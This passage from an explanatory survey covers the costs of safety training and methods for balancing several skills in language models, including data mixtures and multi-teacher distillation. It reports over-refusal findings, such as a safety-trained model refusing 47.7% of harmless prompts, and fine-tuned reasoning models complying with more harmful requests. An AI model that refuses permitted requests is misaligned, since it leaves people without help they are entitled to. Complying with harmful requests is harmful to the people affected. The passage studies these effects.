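| 1.5 billion | 30.98 | 82.66 | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 | 92.80 | 65.50 | 64.82 |
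| 14 billion | 65.80 | 94.28 | 73.35 | 73.84 |

An average can hide an alignment tax. The 14-billion-parameter model's general score rose by 0.49 points even though its MMLU score fell by 3.1. Solving 21 AIME problems instead of 20 added 0.67 points to the average, which would otherwise have fallen. If the team used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a 3.1-point fall is far outside item-sampling noise. MMLU also fell, from 86.63 to 85.29, when the team applied the method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

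The evidence for the gradient correction itself is weak. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench gap seems to amount to two problems, and chance could explain the lower scores on both benchmarks.

The general average also leaves out refusals of harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7%, and the model trained with SAVeR² refused 47.7%. The trained model's safety scores match those in the table, so it is probably the version that got the good general scores. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced these refusals to 22.3% but also lowered average safety on two sets of harmful prompts from 99.0% to 96.1%.

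### A case where both improved

Alignment also includes honesty, and Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *FINER* that they improved it without a general loss of performance. They studied models that describe images and often accept a false detail in a question, such as a chrome bumper on a car whose bumper is yellow. They used DPO and LoRA to train four models to prefer answers that correct the mistake over answers that go along with it, and also included questions with no mistake. Accuracy on their own tests rose by up to 25.4 points.

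The team worried that the models might become too quick to say no, so it ran six general benchmarks. The averages rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Most of the individual changes are too small to interpret, but of the 24 scores across models and benchmarks, 20 rose, three stayed the same and one fell, by 0.6 points. That consistency makes a substantial general loss unlikely, even though related models tend to err on the same questions.

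The choice of training method had a large effect. When Xiao and colleagues used SFT on the preferred answers alone, one model's score on MMStar, a general test, fell from 68.0 to 63.3. With DPO on the same questions, it scored 68.3. SFT also lowered the model's score on one of the target tests from 74.2 to 37.5.

In the same set of tests, RLAIF-V, an older method for reducing false descriptions, lowered the score on NaturalBench by 7.5 points. NaturalBench tests how well models understand combinations of objects and details. The six-benchmark average fell by only 0.6 points, from 46.3 to 45.7, because small gains on other benchmarks partly offset the drop.

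*FINER* is evidence against a general alignment tax, but it doesn't directly contradict *Safety Tax*. Noticing a false detail requires looking closely at the image, which also helps on general vision tests. Learning to refuse harmful requests has no such obvious connection to mathematics.

### A cost of the goal or of the training

When s1.1-7B learned to refuse, its reasoning loss ranged from 39 points to none depending on the data and training settings, so the alignment tax doesn't come from the goal alone. The same dataset can also have very different effects. STAR-1 lowered the reasoning average of s1.1-7B by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, but lowered the general scores of three DeepSeek models by only 2.5 to 4.7 points in Sun and colleagues' tests. The models, settings and benchmarks all differed, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the gap.

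The order of training may matter too. *Safety Tax* added safety data in a separate last stage, with nothing to maintain reasoning. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had mixed safety data with the rest of the training data, and the average score on the eleven other benchmarks was about 0.6 points higher with the safety data than without it. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the safety data lowered the average.

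The large losses in reasoning therefore seem to come mainly from particular data and methods. Refusals of harmless requests are stronger evidence that safety training itself has a downside. Some harmless requests look like harmful ones, so a model that becomes more cautious about harmful requests will often become more cautious about harmless ones too. The size of this effect also depends on the data. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal. It answered only 49.8% after training with DirectRefusal, but 81.2% after training with R1-ACT, which also teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful.

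### Safety shifts after ordinary fine-tuning

Training for other skills can also make a model less safe. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions, while the three reasoning models built from it did so for 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. All three had learned to reason at length, but the increase ranged from 13 to 44 percentage points.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested 213 publicly shared fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it. They compared each with its original on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, from malware to fraud. A judge model rated how far each response complied with the harmful request, from 1 to 5.

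A shift of less than 0.08 on that scale counted as "largely unchanged". In Yoshida and colleagues' held-out test data, between 44% and 65% of model-category combinations seem to fit this label. The rest included shifts in both directions, some of them substantial, so the average over all the models could be close to zero even if many had changed. The collection may also include models deliberately trained to refuse less, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on harmless tasks. Because the shifts differ so much between models, developers have to run safety tests on each fine-tuned version rather than assume it behaves like the original.

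## Training for several skills at once

Most developers want one model that is good at several things. When they change the training data or method, the new model may improve at one skill while getting worse at another, or it may improve without getting worse at any. The average score across an evaluation suite can rise in both cases.

### The Pareto front

In *UI-MOPD*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to operate computers and phones. The table shows the percentage of 361 desktop tasks and 117 phone tasks that three of their models completed.

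| Model | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| A, fine-tuned on desktop examples | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| B, fine-tuned on phone examples | 35.8 | 12.8 |
| C, trained on both with a teacher for each | 38.2 | 12.0 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good at every skill and better at one or more. B and C both dominate A, so someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose A. Neither B nor C dominates the other, since C is better on desktops and B is better on phones. The models that no other available model dominates make up the Pareto front. A training method moves the front if its model dominates one that was on it. If its model is better at one skill and worse at another, the method has only added another option.

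These definitions treat the scores as exact, but only A's failure on phones is clear. B leads on phones by a single task, and C leads on desktops by about nine tasks, or 2.4 points, with an unpaired standard error of 3.6 points.

A weighted average ranks one model above another even when both are on the front. With equal weights, C wins by 25.1 to 24.3, and B wins only if phones get more than 75% of the weight. Lian and colleagues also use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which penalizes imbalance and puts B ahead, 18.9 to 18.3. They call C the best of its group on this measure, but that group excludes B, which they list separately as a reference model. Neither average shows that the choice was between one phone task and nine desktop tasks.

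Some models on the Pareto front never have the highest weighted average, whatever the weights. Suppose three models score (80, 40), (40, 80) and (58, 58) on two skills, so that none dominates another. For any choice of weights, one of the two lopsided models averages at least 60, so a search for the highest average will never return the balanced model, even if most users would prefer it.

### Choosing the data mixture

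The simplest way to balance skills is to change how much training data each one gets. A data mixture gives each source a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With 200,000 examples and weights of 0.5 for mathematics, 0.3 for code and 0.2 for conversation, the model trains on 100,000 mathematics examples, 60,000 code examples and 40,000 conversation examples.

Testing a data mixture takes a whole training run, so teams can't try many. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian optimization to choose which mixtures to try. A statistical model learns from the mixtures already tested and predicts the score of every other mixture, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The method then picks a mixture whose predicted score is high or very uncertain, trains on it, adds the result and repeats. It runs most of the early experiments on small models, which take less compute. In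 a search over the Tülu 3 data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it found its best mixture more than five times as fast as an earlier method.

The search optimizes an unweighted average over all the validation sets, so it returns one point on the front. The averages plotted for the 7-billion-parameter model span only half a point, from 58.9% to 59.4%. In the Tülu 3 study, changing only the training seed moved a similar average by 0.3 points. The best of many runs will also look better than it is. A team that keeps the separate benchmark scores from each run can plot the front without further training and choose a point deliberately.

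A team can also select individual examples. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) combined the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data with SmolTalk, Hugging Face's dataset for small conversational models. Mathematics and code make up about half of Tülu 3, and 95% of its examples are single exchanges, whereas 70% of SmolTalk's are longer conversations. A Llama model labelled every example by task type and rated the quality of the request and the response.

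In a trial on a tenth of the data, researchers first selected by quality alone, keeping examples with an excellent request and a highly rated response. This cut the share of information-seeking questions to 12%, from 20% in SmolTalk and 25% in Tülu 3, and the resulting Llama model scored lower on code than models trained on either source. They then added back about 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the task types whose share had shrunk. The HumanEval score rose from 48.8 to 51.2, a gain equivalent to four of its 164 tasks. The IFEval score, which the change was meant to raise, fell from 64.4 to 63.9, although it rose by 3.3 points in a smaller model.

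Applying the recipe to all the data produced TuluTalk, a dataset of 808,000 examples, which is 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training on each dataset.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| BigBenchHard | 39.1 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
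| GSM8K | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |

TuluTalk and SmolTalk are different points on the front. The published results give identical rows for two of the 14 benchmarks, apparently by mistake. On the other twelve, TuluTalk scores higher than SmolTalk on eight and lower on four, with an average lead of 0.06 points. TuluTalk comes close to moving the front when compared with Tülu 3, scoring higher on nine of the twelve and lower only on MATH and the two coding tests. The gap on HumanEval, one of those coding tests, is about three tasks.

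Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more base models, and TuluTalk had the highest average every time, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. If the three datasets were equally good and the five results independent, a dataset named in advance would have a 1 in 243 chance of coming first all five times. The models were tested on shared benchmark items, so the evidence is weaker than that, but a small real gain seems likely. Training on fewer examples also saves compute, even if the gain isn't real.

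### A specialist teacher for each domain

Instead of mixing the data, a team can train a specialist for each skill and then combine the specialists in one model. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation does this in five steps, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe it:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. Train a separate copy with RL in each domain. These specialists become the teachers. The runs don't depend on one another, so different groups can work in parallel, each with its own settings.
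3. Take the model from step 1 as the student and let it answer prompts from all the domains.
4. Send each answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been in its own writing.
5. Update the student with the token scores, then return to step 3.

The score of a token is:

token score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

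If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the score is ln 2, or about +0.7, and the update makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student 40%, the score is about −1.4 and the token becomes less probable. Over many answers, these updates reduce the KL divergence between student and teacher on text the student itself writes.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B in three domains: contest mathematics (AIME 2025 and 2026), instruction following (IFBench and IFEval) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). They compared it with four alternatives: mixed RL, which trains on all the domains together; RL on one domain after another; SFT on the specialists' answers; and merging, which combines the specialists' parameters without further training. The merging method in the table adds each specialist's parameter changes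 to the shared starting model.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist in each domain | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Mixed RL | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| One domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Merged specialists | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
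| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |

The normalized score is the share of each specialist's gain that a method recovers, averaged over the three domains. It is also a weighted average, in which a point gained in mathematics counts about two and a half times as much as a point gained in instruction following, because the mathematics specialist gained only 9 points and the instruction specialist gained 24.

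All the methods moved the front beyond the starting model, and the gains in instruction following and software are far larger than the noise. It is less certain that multi-teacher distillation moved it further than mixed RL. Distillation's domain averages are 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 points higher, but it scores lower on AIME 2025 and IFEval. More than 60% of its lead in the normalized score comes from solving eight more of the 500 software tasks, where a single score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The researchers ran the software and instruction tests once and reported no repeated training runs. Distillation is better than merging at mathematics and software but worse at instruction following, so the choice between them depends on which skills matter more.

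The student reached its plateau after about 25,000 instruction prompts and 30,000 software prompts, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The total amount of training was not smaller, however, because training the specialists first took 150,000 to 175,000 answers per domain.

At a much larger scale, Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 2.2 points below its teacher on IFBench and 0.8 below on SWE-bench Verified.

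### A stronger teacher that made the student worse

Ma and colleagues then replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's mathematics average fell to 48.6, below its starting score of 50.0. They also tested a variant that compares probabilities for the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student chose. This variant had worked nearly as well with the original specialist, but with the larger teacher the student's mathematics score collapsed to 0.7. That student still repaired 51.2% of the software bugs, so a team that tested only software would have missed the collapse.

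The collapse is much too large to be evaluation noise. The researchers think it happened because the larger model, unlike the specialist, did not come from the same checkpoint as the student or write in much the same way. At the start of training, the KL divergence per token was 0.19 with the larger model and 0.04 with the specialist. When the teacher assigns low probability to most of the student's tokens, nearly all the scores are negative, so the student learns what to avoid but gets little guidance about what to write instead.

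This comparison changed the teacher's size, origin and training at once. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested more teacher-student pairs, with one teacher at a time. Students learned more from teachers that shared their starting checkpoint than from stronger teachers that did not. In both main comparisons the unrelated teacher was also larger, so the effects of origin and size remain hard to separate. The unrelated teachers still improved the students, so a different origin doesn't always cause a collapse.

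### Teachers that affect other domains

Li and colleagues found that a teacher can change a student's other skills even when each prompt is sent to the right teacher. When student and teacher shared an origin, training on mathematics prompts alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in coding, about as close as training on coding prompts did. Weaknesses also carried over. A mathematics specialist that was worse than the student at science lowered the student's science score, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

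When a student has two teachers, each therefore affects every skill. The researchers paired JustRL, which is better at mathematics, with Nemotron, which is better at science, coding and instruction following. JustRL taught the mathematics prompts and Nemotron taught the rest. As JustRL's share of the prompts grew, the student's scores in science, coding and instruction following fell towards JustRL's. When the teachers swapped roles, a larger share for Nemotron raised those three scores, even though it was now teaching mathematics.

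The table gives the student's average on two difficult mathematics benchmarks. It was 11.9 before training.

| Prompts, JustRL to Nemotron | JustRL teaches mathematics | Nemotron teaches mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 2 | 26.4 | – |
| 25 to 8 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| 1 to 1 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| 8 to 25 | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| 2 to 25 | 25.1 | – |

Most differences within a column are a point or less, which is too small to rank neighbouring mixtures. Overall, changing the mixture still moves the model along the front, adding some of one teacher's strengths and losing some of the other's. Some mixtures may be bad choices. Going from an even split to a 25-to-2 split added 0.1 points in mathematics while the other three scores fell.

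The difference between the columns is larger. With an even split, the student scored 4.3 points higher when the teacher that was better at mathematics taught it. The two students differed slightly, because one had already had ten steps of distillation in science and instruction following. The gap still suggests that routing matters, even if it can't confine a teacher's effects to its own domain.

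In another pairing, a 7-billion-parameter student learned mathematics from an unrelated 14-billion-parameter model, and science and instruction following from Polaris-7B, which shared the student's origin and was also excellent at mathematics. Contrary to the usual effect of adding data, the student got worse on all four mathematics benchmarks as the share of mathematics prompts grew. The extra prompts had replaced some of Polaris's, and Polaris was the more effective mathematics teacher.

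Ma and colleagues saw no such imbalance, and their student recovered 91% to 95% of the gain in every domain. One possible reason is that each specialist was trained in only one domain, starting from the student's own checkpoint. Outside that domain, it may have stayed close to the student's level and influenced the student less. Ma and colleagues report each specialist's scores only in its own domain, so their results can't confirm this.

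### Giving short answers enough weight

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found a different cause of imbalance. They trained SmolLM3-3B with three teachers. The student recovered 53% of the specialist's gain in mathematics and 40% in code, but only 23% in instruction following. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other two domains. The training loss averages over tokens, so instruction following had almost no influence on the updates.

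They also checked whether the teachers' predictions conflicted. All three teachers scored the same tokens, and their highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of them. Training without the tokens that had the most disagreement lowered the suite average by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so those tokens were probably useful. These results don't conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, whose teachers had much more varied training.

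Open-MOPD makes three changes. The first weights tokens so that each domain contributes a third of the total, which makes an instruction-following token count about 48 times as much as a mathematics token. The second shifts weight towards the domains where the student's probabilities still differ most from the teacher's. When several updates reuse one batch of answers, the third recalculates the student's probabilities before each update.

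| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Merged specialists | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| Plain distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| Plain distillation, new batch settings | 21.6 | 19.7 | 46.5 | 29.3 |
| Open-MOPD, new batch settings | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |
| Separate student for each domain | 23.2 | 21.7 | 49.8 | 31.6 |

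The reported gain is 3.2 points, from 28.05 to 31.24. The new batch settings alone raised plain distillation's score by 1.2 points, so the three changes account for about 2.0 points of the gain.

On its own, the first change only moved the model along the front, adding 3.9 points in instruction following and losing 0.7 in mathematics. The three changes together raised scores in every domain compared with plain distillation at the same settings, so on these scores they moved the front itself. The largest gain, 3.1 points in instruction following, is about two standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired tests. That estimate doesn't account for training-seed noise, so the gain is promising but not conclusive. Open-MOPD is an alternative to merged specialists, scoring 3.0 points higher in instruction following and 0.7 points lower in code.

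### Weighting by what the student still lacks

A student can write differently from its teacher and still do the task equally well. When that happens, Open-MOPD's second change gives weight to a domain that may not need it. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each domain by how far the student's success rate is below its teacher's. It raises a domain's weight further if the student falls more than 2 points below its own best success rate there. Training starts from the merged specialists rather than the fine-tuned model. Harmon and colleagues found that merging doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, but here it gave a strong start.

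This capability-aware method averaged 32.2 on the same six benchmarks, compared with 31.5 for the merged model it started from. Mathematics rose by 1.5 points and instruction following by 1.8, but code fell by 1.1, so the method moved the model to another point on the front.

In this study, plain distillation averaged 31.36 and Open-MOPD 31.39, so Open-MOPD's earlier lead of 2 to 3 points shrank to 0.03. This isn't a clean replication, because the training budgets differed from those in the original study and the starting checkpoint for these two runs is unclear. Still, Open-MOPD's advantage may depend on the training setup.

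The capability-aware method's 0.83-point lead over Open-MOPD is also fragile. It comes almost entirely from leads of 2.2 points on AIME 2024 (less than one of 30 problems) and 3.3 points on IFBench (about ten of 300 prompts, each answered once). Open-MOPD was slightly ahead on three of the other four tests.

The two studies also tested some of the same released checkpoints. The starting model averaged 25.67 in one study and 24.92 in the other, and the three specialists averaged 32.35 and 31.10. These gaps of 0.75 and 1.25 points come from differences in the evaluation and are about as large as the newer method's reported lead. A ranking based on a difference of less than a point could easily change if another laboratory ran the evaluation.

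Noise also affects the weights during training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that small gaps in estimated ability may be unreliable. At each training step, the method tests the student on only four prompts per domain, with four answers to each, and it smooths the results over many steps. If success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 40 points, the smoothed estimate still has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, more than twice the 2-point fall that counts as a regression. Comparing the current estimate with the best one so far makes false alarms more likely, because the best estimate tends to be too high by chance. The safeguard raised the weight of mathematics in 172 of the 200 steps, and some of the regressions it responded to were probably due to chance.
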